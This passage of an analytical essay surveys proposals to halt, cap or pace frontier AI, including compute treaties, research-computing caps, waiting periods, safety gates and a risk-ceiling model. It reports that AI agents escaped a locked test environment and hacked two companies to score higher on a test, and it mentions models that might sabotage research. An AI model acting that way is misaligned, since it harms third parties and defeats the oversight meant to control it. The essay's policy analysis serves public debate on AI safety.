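How good life must be at the chosen level to justify stopping there depends on the risk of continuing. Let p be the chance that further development ends in extinction, and let V be the value of the future if development goes well, as a multiple of the value of the stopped world. Continuing has the higher expected value when (1 − p)V is greater than 1.

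| Risk of extinction (p) | Continuing is better if success is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times the stopped world |
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If the risk is the 5 per cent that H.F. mentioned, stopping is justified only if the stopped world would be at least 95 per cent as good as the best that technology could offer. Very few people who expect much from technology would accept that it would be. The argument for stopping therefore needs either a far higher risk or a reason not to compare expected values, and the phrase "good enough" suggests such a reason.

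### Is present life good enough?

The first reply on the forum was that such a world would not be terrible, apart from the suffering of farmed and wild animals, but that a world with the forbidden technologies would be much better. Bostrom made a more severe version of this objection in 2013, when he listed permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. Humanity might stagnate by collapsing and never recovering, by collapsing repeatedly, or by settling on a plateau.

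Bostrom counts a permanent plateau as a catastrophe, even though it could be pleasant for everyone on it, because of what humanity would miss. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would make 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. His lower estimate for the part of the universe that humanity could reach is equivalent to about 10³² such lives. By that measure, staying on Earth for good would lose almost as much as dying out.

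When a reader made a similar point with a table of possible future populations, H.F. replied that even the smallest were vast. This shows that a world that stopped at a fixed level of technology would be well worth having, but Bostrom can accept this and still want a larger population.

Several moral views reject his verdict. One is satisficing, which lets people choose an option that is good enough even when a better one is available. A satisficer has to say for whom the option must be good enough. In 2010 more than a billion people lived in extreme poverty, and about 7 million children died before the age of five. Kurzweil cited the precarious lives of the poor as a reason to continue technological progress. A satisficer can answer that wider use of existing medicine and farming methods would prevent most of this harm, and H.F.'s terms allow that wider use.

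Ageing is harder to deal with in this way, because death by about 100 is one of the proposal's terms. One reader wrote that dying is bad and saw no reason why a ban on AGI should rule out longer lives. H.F. replied that research on ageing at human speed might take centuries, and that refusing to accept natural limits leads people to seek out new dangers. This is a fair argument against dangerous methods, but not against doctors extending lives safely.

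Suffering-focused ethics gives priority to reducing suffering over creating happiness. H.F. leaned towards this view and argued that a smaller population is better because it contains less suffering. A reader then asked H.F. to choose between an eternal utopia, perfect except for one very mild headache, and eternal nothingness. H.F. found the utopia more attractive but concluded that nothingness was the more rational choice.

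This answer undermines the original proposal. If an empty universe is better than a nearly perfect one, extinction cannot be an outcome worth sacrificing almost anything to avoid. Yet H.F. also called extinction "a uniquely tragic event". Someone who cares mainly about suffering has a reason to stop people from spreading misery to other planets, but less reason to preserve the world of 2010, in which people killed tens of billions of farmed animals a year.

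H.F.'s other view was that value depends on human continuity. H.F. held that human beings are biological, mortal and Earthbound, and that minds running on computers would be machines with some human heritage. If this is right, Bostrom's larger numbers matter little, and a plateau on Earth would lose almost nothing. This view fits the proposal best because it explains why extinction would be terrible and why transformed descendants would not make up for it.

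The weakness of the continuity argument is its definition of "human". Most people would regard a woman who lived to 130 because doctors had cured her cancer as human, and would say the same of a child born on the Moon. A person can want humanity to continue, and oppose replacing it with machines, without objecting to longer lives or births on the Moon. Continuity therefore supports a narrower cut-off than the one H.F. described.

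### How much of the risk would a stop remove?

The figures for the risk of extinction are mostly guesses. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". H.F. took 5 per cent from a survey of AI researchers.

These estimates also measure different risks. Leslie's covers human extinction in general, including dangers that would remain after a stop, such as nuclear war. Only the part of the risk that stopping removes counts in favour of stopping. If continuing carried a 30 per cent risk and stopping still carried 12 per cent, continuing would be better once success was worth 1.26 times the stopped world, instead of the 1.4 times needed if stopping carried no risk. A supporter of the stop therefore has to show both that new technology is dangerous and that life without it would be much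 safer.

### Can a stopped world last?

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that humanity could safely stop at a chosen level of technology. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he warns that it could stagnate at an unsustainable level. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff, without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. If technology had stopped in the 1920s, people would have had to keep burning fossil fuels or give up most of their energy.

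*The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a critical review in The New Republic, says that MacAskill finds stagnation terrifying but treats climate change and nuclear war as setbacks that need not doom civilization. These judgements are compatible, because people might well recover from one such disaster, but a stagnant civilization remains exposed to repeated ones.

Energy is not a serious problem for H.F.'s world, because engineers could go on improving solar panels and reactors. Nuclear weapons are more of a problem. One reader expected a nuclear war every 200 years or so, which would mean fifty wars in 10,000 years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving them all. At 5 per cent, that would fall to about 8 per cent. H.F. replied that some people would probably live through a full-scale nuclear war. That may be true of any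 particular war, but humanity would last the 10,000 years only if some people lived through all fifty.

A collapse would probably also end the ban, since the treaty and its inspectors would disappear with the civilization that created them. The survivors might not remember why anyone had wanted a ban. If they rebuilt, they would one day be able to develop AGI again, possibly with less warning than people have now. The collapse that H.F. was willing to accept would therefore delay AGI for a long time but not prevent it permanently. According to Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), MacAskill wants to leave oil and gas in the ground so that survivors could industrialize again. For someone who wants technology to stop for good, the drawback is that an easier recovery would also make it easier to resume technological development.

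Stagnation might also damage a society's values. In a passage quoted by Bella Caledonia, MacAskill argues that people in a stagnant world would have less economic reason for critical thinking and scientific inquiry, so values "favouring hierarchy and conformity" would spread. He mentions the hypothesis that the Islamic Golden Age ended partly because an anti-scientific religious ideology helped political elites entrench their power. In that example the ideology comes before the stagnation, and Bella Caledonia fairly asks which causes which. Inquiry also doesn't depend only on economic growth, since scholars founded the universities of Bologna and Oxford centuries before any country had sustained growth.

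### Can anyone enforce it?

In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom called giving up technological development in general "hardly realistic", because inventors everywhere would have to stop. He was more favourable to narrow limits. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to separate uranium isotopes, which could make bomb fuel cheaper to produce and easier to hide.

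Bostrom guesses that if a single person could cause a catastrophe, halving the number of people willing to do so might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Governments would need policing good enough to stop any individual, and a global authority strong enough to stop any state. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

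Bostrom does not claim that such a system would be worth having. Despots could use it to crush opposition, and people might become timid if they thought someone was recording everything they did. If a world government fell under a bad ideology, people might have no outside example of a better way. Such a regime could last as long as the ban it enforced, and the stop might then cause the permanent loss it was meant to prevent.

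He proposed this machinery to make it safe to continue developing technology, rather than to stop it. Police who could catch everyone building a forbidden device could often catch everyone misusing a permitted one. So the better a government is at enforcing a permanent ban, the less it usually needs one. The exception is a technology that is dangerous even when its users mean well, as many people fear superintelligence would be. The case for a permanent stop is strongest there, because catching criminals would not help much.

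Enforcement also tends to get harder with time, because permitted technologies make the forbidden one cheaper. Suppose a forbidden project costs $10 billion today and the cost halves every five years. It would cost about $10 million after fifty years and $10,000 after a hundred. Inspectors who began by watching a few companies would end up watching almost everyone, unless the ban also covered whatever was making the project cheaper. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban that broad for AI, covering computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms.

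H.F. came to doubt that a permanent stop was possible. One reader had argued that technology advances because many people want money and prestige and consumers want the products, whatever anyone thinks of the human condition. H.F. at first replied that Western capitalism need not set the limits of what is possible. In a note added to the question by 15 January 2024, H.F. wrote that permanently stalling technological progress was no longer a realistic option and that even a long pause in AI development might not be feasible. H.F. did not withdraw the claim that a stop would be desirable.

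### Barnett's fear of a pause that never ends

Others worry that a halt would be too easy to keep. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, distinguishes moratoriums that governments or scientists quickly lift from those that governments later turn into indefinite bans. He puts the halts in recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research among those lifted quickly. Nuclear testing followed the second pattern. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing voluntarily in 1958 and resumed within a few years, but in 1963 they signed a treaty that indefinitely banned all but underground tests.

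Barnett saw a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite de facto ban on AI development. He thought this would probably do more harm than good, and that campaigners who ask for a pause without saying what kind could make a ban more likely. Part of the concern is totalitarian rule, since a permanent worldwide halt needs somebody with the power to maintain it.

Campaigners can answer part of this by saying what would end the pause. Even if an indefinite pause would be a bad goal, calling for a pause need not lead to tyranny. The record so far fits the title of an essay listed in EA Forum's *AI pause debate 2023*, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. The 14-day rule and the test ban have both lasted for decades without a world government. But few people wanted to do what they forbade, and both left some loopholes. A ban on something lucrative that anyone could eventually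 do at home would be much harder to sustain.

Nuclear power is the best evidence for Barnett's view, because strict rules helped stop an industry that people wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* remarks that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prevented major accidents from 1975 onwards by not letting any plants be built. This is an exaggeration, since the Three Mile Island accident happened in that period and dozens of reactors already on order opened. But regulators do get more blame for accidents than for plants that nobody builds, so an AI regulator with the same incentives might never find a good moment to end a pause.

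### Can a permanent halt stay revisable?

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out in a footnote that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition. H.F. had also noticed that Yudkowsky would not say that people should never develop AGI.

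The Biological Weapons Convention also has no end date, but any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in jeopardy. A treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would formally be a fixed cut-off, even if its supporters privately saw it as a pause. If it stated what the geniuses had to achieve before work could resume, it would become a safety gate.

Bostrom's objection to permanent stagnation applies only if the halt is never lifted. If people lift it after a century, they lose what they would have lost in any other delay of that length, but they keep the rest of the future. But a halt may last longer than its supporters intended. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero and to consider other limits by 1990. The zero limit is still in force, because changing it takes a three-quarters majority. If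 MacAskill is right about conformity, a society that had lived under a halt for several generations might also no longer want to question it.

A ban on technology beyond a chosen level would be hard to keep for ten thousand years, or about 400 generations. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of lifting the ban, it would have only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting to the end. To give it an even chance, people would have to make it so rigid that each generation had less than a 0.2 per cent chance of lifting it. A ban that rigid would be nearly impossible to correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

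Yudkowsky and Soares do not need anything so rigid, since their treaty only has to last until people can build superintelligence safely. It must still allow whatever would make that possible. H.F.'s terms would forbid the engineered geniuses as a transhumanist project, and so rule out the means Yudkowsky and Soares rely on to end the treaty. Allowing the geniuses has its own danger, because people clever enough to build a safe superintelligence might also be able to build an unsafe one in secret.

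## Proposals to pace or cap frontier AI

A draft of the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want already exists, as do many alternatives. Campaigners, researchers and AI companies have published plans to restrain frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time, ranging from a permanent ban to a two-week waiting period.

### Bans and caps on computing power

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*. Only a later Congress could lift the ban. It would be hard to enforce because nobody can easily tell whether people could control a system that does not exist yet.

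Other supporters of a ban would limit computing power instead. Training a more capable model usually takes more computation, which requires thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can find and count. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty on these lines in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took in 2022. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility.

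The two limits complement each other. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster just under the size limit could make little progress. The halt would last until people could develop AI without risking a catastrophe, and the draft gives no date for that.

Better methods could undermine the threshold. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would match a run of about 1.8 × 10²⁶ today, roughly nine times the computing used to train GPT-4. MIRI would therefore also ban research into better methods and let the treaty's technical body lower the threshold. This would address the problem in principle, but inspectors would have much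 more trouble detecting a small group doing research on ordinary computers than counting chips.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), proposed caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. He wanted to allow powerful tools but keep out systems that combine high intelligence with generality and autonomy. Governments would track large amounts of computing and enforce the caps, which have no expiry date, partly through security features in the chips.

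No publicly known model had passed the training cap when Aguirre wrote, which made the limit easy to accept, as with the 14-day rule in 1990. But a dangerous system might need less computing than the cap allows. To address this, Aguirre proposes making developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. Liability deters companies that expect to be around to pay, so it is weakest against the catastrophe that is his main concern.

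FLI also organised a short public statement in October 2025, which had more than 50,000 signatories when AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. This is a safety gate with a political condition added. The signatories did not name anyone to decide when the conditions are met, and without such a decision-maker the prohibition works as a cut-off. People of very different politics probably could not have agreed on these details in a short statement, but anyone who turns it into law will have to settle them.

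### Temporary halts

FLI had asked for much less in March 2023, when it called on every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused.

In January 2025, Buterin proposed cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, without depending on laboratories to agree. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep working. Each signature would apply to every such chip in the world or to none, so no government could exempt its own data centres. Buterin offered this as a fallback in case liability law proved too weak.

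Chips already in use lack the necessary feature and would keep running. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would take a little over three years for these older chips to fall below a tenth of the total, and nearly seven to fall below a hundredth. Governments would have to require the feature long before they knew whether they needed it. The cut would also affect everyone who uses large AI chips, including medical researchers.

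The AI Futures Project has proposed a version that needs no new hardware. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list four options for the US government. The first is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the halt by making companies devote all their computing to serving outside customers. Lifland and colleagues intend it to last only until officials have a rule that lets training resume, and would skip it if catastrophic abilities seemed far enough away.

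*AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's larger plan, depends on an international agreement for its long delay, and governments reach that agreement before they seriously regulate AI at home. This is the plan's weakest point, because everything has to wait for a treaty between rivals. A month after publishing it, Lifland and colleagues wrote that in reality it may be good to start at home and expand from there.

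### The letter and the essay

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had shaken even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

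A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control them, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people control the speed of automated AI development.

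The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to a count quoted by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These were small minorities, but they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

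Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi thought the vagueness was a strength, because people who disagree about the danger could all sign. Nate Soares objected that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising its potential benefits to commuters. He also doubted that "security measures" would work against machines that had begun to improve themselves. Soares is right that the wording hides how far apart the signatories are. One of them, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, wanted to be able to impose an indefinite ban, while a colleague promised to fight to make sure nobody pauses forever.

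In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast. AI was already helping to build its successors, and he feared what agents more capable than those in the Hugging Face attack might do. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

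The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Dario Amodei's plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States would keep its lead during a slowdown. Sam Altman made the same promise about evaluators, and Elon Musk, of the rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

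### Leicht's case for pacing

By November 2026, "pacing" was a popular term with no agreed meaning. Leicht (2026) tried to define it in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He considers a pause a blunder because work would eventually resume in a worse position. He would prefer developers to go faster when defenders and institutions are coping and slower when they are not, which he compares to flattening the curve of an epidemic.

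Leicht supports pacing because defenders and lawmakers may be unable to keep up with new models, a reason that does not depend on any one danger. Defenders against cyberattacks may still be dealing with one model when someone releases a free model with the same abilities, and a bill may take longer to pass than a company takes to build its next model. Someone could therefore support pacing while opposing most safety rules. Leicht even thinks pacing could suit accelerationists, because politicians who suddenly become frightened might otherwise shut down laboratories or take control of them.

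Leicht draws the contrast with a pause a little too sharply. If defenders are badly behind, the right speed under his own rule might be zero for a while, which developers could not distinguish from a pause. Pacing adds a prior agreement about how work continues afterwards. Leicht lists input limits, safety gates and speed limits as three ways to pace development, and he would combine them in sequence. He also says practical constraints make most of them almost unworkable today.

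### Limits on the computing that goes into research

Input limits have attracted the most interest because computing is easy to measure and companies can accept the idea. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that Meta might move some of its computing from research to serving customers. Lifland and colleagues would require such a shift. For example, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for secret work on better models.

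The duty to publish is clever because auditors would not have to judge whether a project makes AI safer or more capable, which they often cannot tell. The company would have to release all the code and results from that quarter of its computing, with limited exceptions, so competitors would benefit from any capability advance it passed off as safety work. Foreign competitors would benefit too, which is a real drawback. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust both percentages.

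Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how AI companies might account for their computing. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Their example company uses 64 per cent of its computing for research that improves capabilities. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

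A quick calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share of computing used for research from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research computing by a factor of about 4.3. A company whose total computing grows fourfold each year would regain its earlier level of research computing in about a year. If progress depends mainly on available computing, a cap on the share therefore works like a one-off delay, after which the company advances at its old rate. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

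Leicht mainly objects that companies can easily game input limits. In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) largely agree when it comes to the simple form of their scheme, which they say is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could label capability research as something else, or do it on computers that aren't counted. They argue that stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, a company with a 15 per cent cap might be using 21 per cent.

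One of Dean and Larsen's checks is to publish descriptions of about 30 projects that supposedly do not improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. If 2 per cent of that computing were mislabelled, a sample would include an offending project about 45 per cent of the time. With a new sample every two weeks, the chance of at least one appearing within six months would be over 99.9 per cent. Random checks can therefore find mislabelled projects if readers can recognise them from the descriptions. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research, and a company could exploit that without lying.

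### Speed limits on AI that builds AI

Lifland and colleagues offer an alternative to the 70 and 25 per cent minimums. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The company could sell its newest model at once, but its researchers would have to work with older ones. The rule would also postpone the moment when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor.

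In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei named five principles for legislation. One is speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Common Dreams reports a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that an agency could extend it. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work.

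The length of the wait matters most when AI does the research quickly. The figures in this table are invented, and assume that each generation of models can only be built with help from the previous one. They also assume that building a generation takes four months if people do much of the work, or one month if AI does nearly all of it.

| Wait before a model may help with research | Generations a year, four months each | Generations a year, one month each |
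|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3 |
| Nine months | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's rule would slow the company only a little at the slower pace and would still allow eight generations a year at the faster one. A nine-month wait would hold even a fully automated company to about one generation a year. None of the waits limits how much each generation can improve. Amodei's waits would take a long time to add up to the extra year or two he wants. A 90-day wait per generation would add a year after four generations, and a 60-day wait would add two years after twelve. These totals assume that researchers make no progress during the waits, but they would still have the previous model to work with.

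An auditor would need to know whether an engineer used the new model to design its successor or to fix the payroll system. The logs Larsen and Dean propose could help, because they would record which model did each piece of internal work and which research jobs it started.

### Safety gates and limits on risk

All these rules restrict computing or time because those are measurable. Lifland and colleagues would prefer to limit the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would require the risk to stay below a maximum, for example 1 per cent existential risk a month. A company could then advance quickly if it had strong evidence of safety. It would also have a reason to choose a safer method even if that method were ten times less efficient.

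A company that stayed at the limit of one per cent a month would run an 11 per cent risk over a year and a 45 per cent risk over five years. If three companies each did so independently, their combined risk would be about 30 per cent in the first year. The one per cent figure is only an example, but anyone who adopts this rule should set a single, far lower limit for the whole industry.

No one knows how to measure such a risk to within 1 per cent. Lifland and colleagues concede that the estimates would be subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable than the others to an incompetent or malicious government. They would use it only after considerable preparation.

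OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Companies would agree not to go below a set score until they could understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. He prefers perplexity to ordinary tests because models soon master those tests, which then no longer measure progress. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* cites OpenAI figures of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. Pachocki has not named a first threshold, and he acknowledges that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could stay at the threshold and still improve its models.

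Amodei's principles also include gates. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises this part of the principles, which would let the government block a model's sale, as well as its training or use inside the company. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

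In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports the aims but doubts that the reports and tests would constrain companies. He thinks a company could satisfy a legal duty to assess risk by writing a document just for that purpose, and says Anthropic has already written one framework for California's AI law and another for its own use. He also reports that evaluators inside the companies are not getting the full access they were promised, because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

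Hot Air, a conservative site, makes the blunter charge that the whole plan is a way to regulate Anthropic's competitors through evaluators connected with Anthropic. AI safety is a small field whose members know and fund one another, so the conflict of interest is worth taking seriously. But the plan also lets government agencies run the tests, which would avoid it. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, who worries about those agencies instead. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. His complaint applies to every gate, and to a waiting period that an agency may keep extending.

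| Proposal | What it limits | What lifts the limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligent AI | A new law | US government |
| MIRI treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, research into better methods | Development becomes safe | Treaty inspectors |
| Aguirre | Training above 10²⁷ operations | Nothing stated | Governments, features in chips |
| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named |
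| Buterin | 90 to 99 per cent of computing | One or two years pass | Three international bodies |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of computing for capability research | A more durable regime replaces it | Independent auditors |
| Lifland and colleagues' lag | Use of new models in AI research | Nine months pass | Auditors |
| Amodei's wait | Use of new models in AI research | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends them | Agency and evaluators |
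| Pachocki | Perplexity below a set score | Companies can monitor their models | Not settled |

The proposals that would stop the most AI work tend to be the vaguest about when it may resume. This is partly because nobody knows what evidence would show that superintelligence was safe, whereas a pause of fixed length, such as ninety days, has a clear end.

### Will any company go first?

A common complaint after the letter and the September essay was that the companies praised pacing without naming a model they would delay. Anthropic has since moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it shares human aims. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and will extend the training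 delay if it is not satisfied by January.

The delay so far is six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, and Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Competitors did not wait, and Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

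Axios described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. In that case inspection alone would not help, because a company that saw its competitors slowing would still race, and only a law with penalties could stop it. But perhaps each company would willingly slow down if it were sure that the others would. Audited reports and embedded evaluators might then be enough, because the companies would need only that assurance. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits this more hopeful account, while Google's releases fit the prisoner's dilemma.

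Competition law is another obstacle because companies that agree among themselves to hold back products may be forming an illegal cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

### Would China catch up?

Opponents of a slowdown usually argue that China would carry on and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models' answers, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from theft. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, who gets less help if the leader slows down.

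Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would slow the United States by a year. With that delay, Chinese companies would end up about five and a half months ahead if they kept their present pace. If they slowed to the pace they could manage without imitation, the United States would still lead by about a month and a half. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American computing would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. For a one-year delay, a month and a half looks like a narrow margin, because it depends on an estimate of how fast Chinese companies would progress without imitation. A three-month delay would leave a much wider margin.

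ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would let companies keep developing models but make them wait longer before releasing each one. Chinese companies would then learn from American models later while American research continued at full speed, so the true gap between the two countries might widen. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities would grow as fast as before. The rule also wouldn't help with dangers that arise inside the companies, such as the Hugging Face attack.

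### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing also dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation is partly true, since Amodei's plan includes keeping advanced chips from China. It will be hard to ask China for cooperation while restricting its supply of chips.

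The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. He also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with leading AI companies, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. The American government had already held back particular models before the letter appeared. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. These were unplanned safety gates on release and did not limit the pace of research.

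Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. It cites polling in which 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly, and four in five want safety rules even if those rules slow development.

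A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives, which 80,000 Hours considers hard to achieve at current levels of concern. It recommends starting with measures that both parties already like, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. This requirement would be a safety gate, though its supporters in Congress might not describe it as pacing.

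## Whether one rule can limit both danger and delay

A law that slowed American AI companies would have to satisfy both people who worry that the work it still allowed wouldn't be safe enough and people who worry that the delay would let China take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when a regulator can reassure both groups. The paper dates from November 2026, so other economists have had little time to check it.

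### Two promises and one unknown

The regulator in the paper promises to keep to a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The risk ceiling caps the hazard rate of an irreversible loss of control over AI. The development deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Twelve months is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had halted. The deadline covers every level because a rival could overtake the leader at an intermediate one.

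The model starts when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, that progress takes 18 months. The company's computing power doubles every six months. Half of that power goes to research that makes AI more capable, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Better AI speeds up the capability research, so the second half of the progress takes only the last three months.

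At any moment the hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

where F is the level of capability. The term h(F) is state risk, the danger of having a model that capable in the world for another month. The term k(F) × pace is step risk, the danger of training a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains in spite of it. An S of 0.69 halves the hazard and an S of 1.39 quarters it. In the basic model, whatever researchers learn from weak models protects people equally well from strong ones.

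Step risk is proportional to pace here, so a steady slowdown makes people safer only if researchers use the extra time to raise S. Both promises therefore depend on how much a month of safety research achieves, which the regulator won't yet know when it has to make them. A company may need anywhere from a short delay to years to meet the same strict ceiling, depending on how productive the research is.

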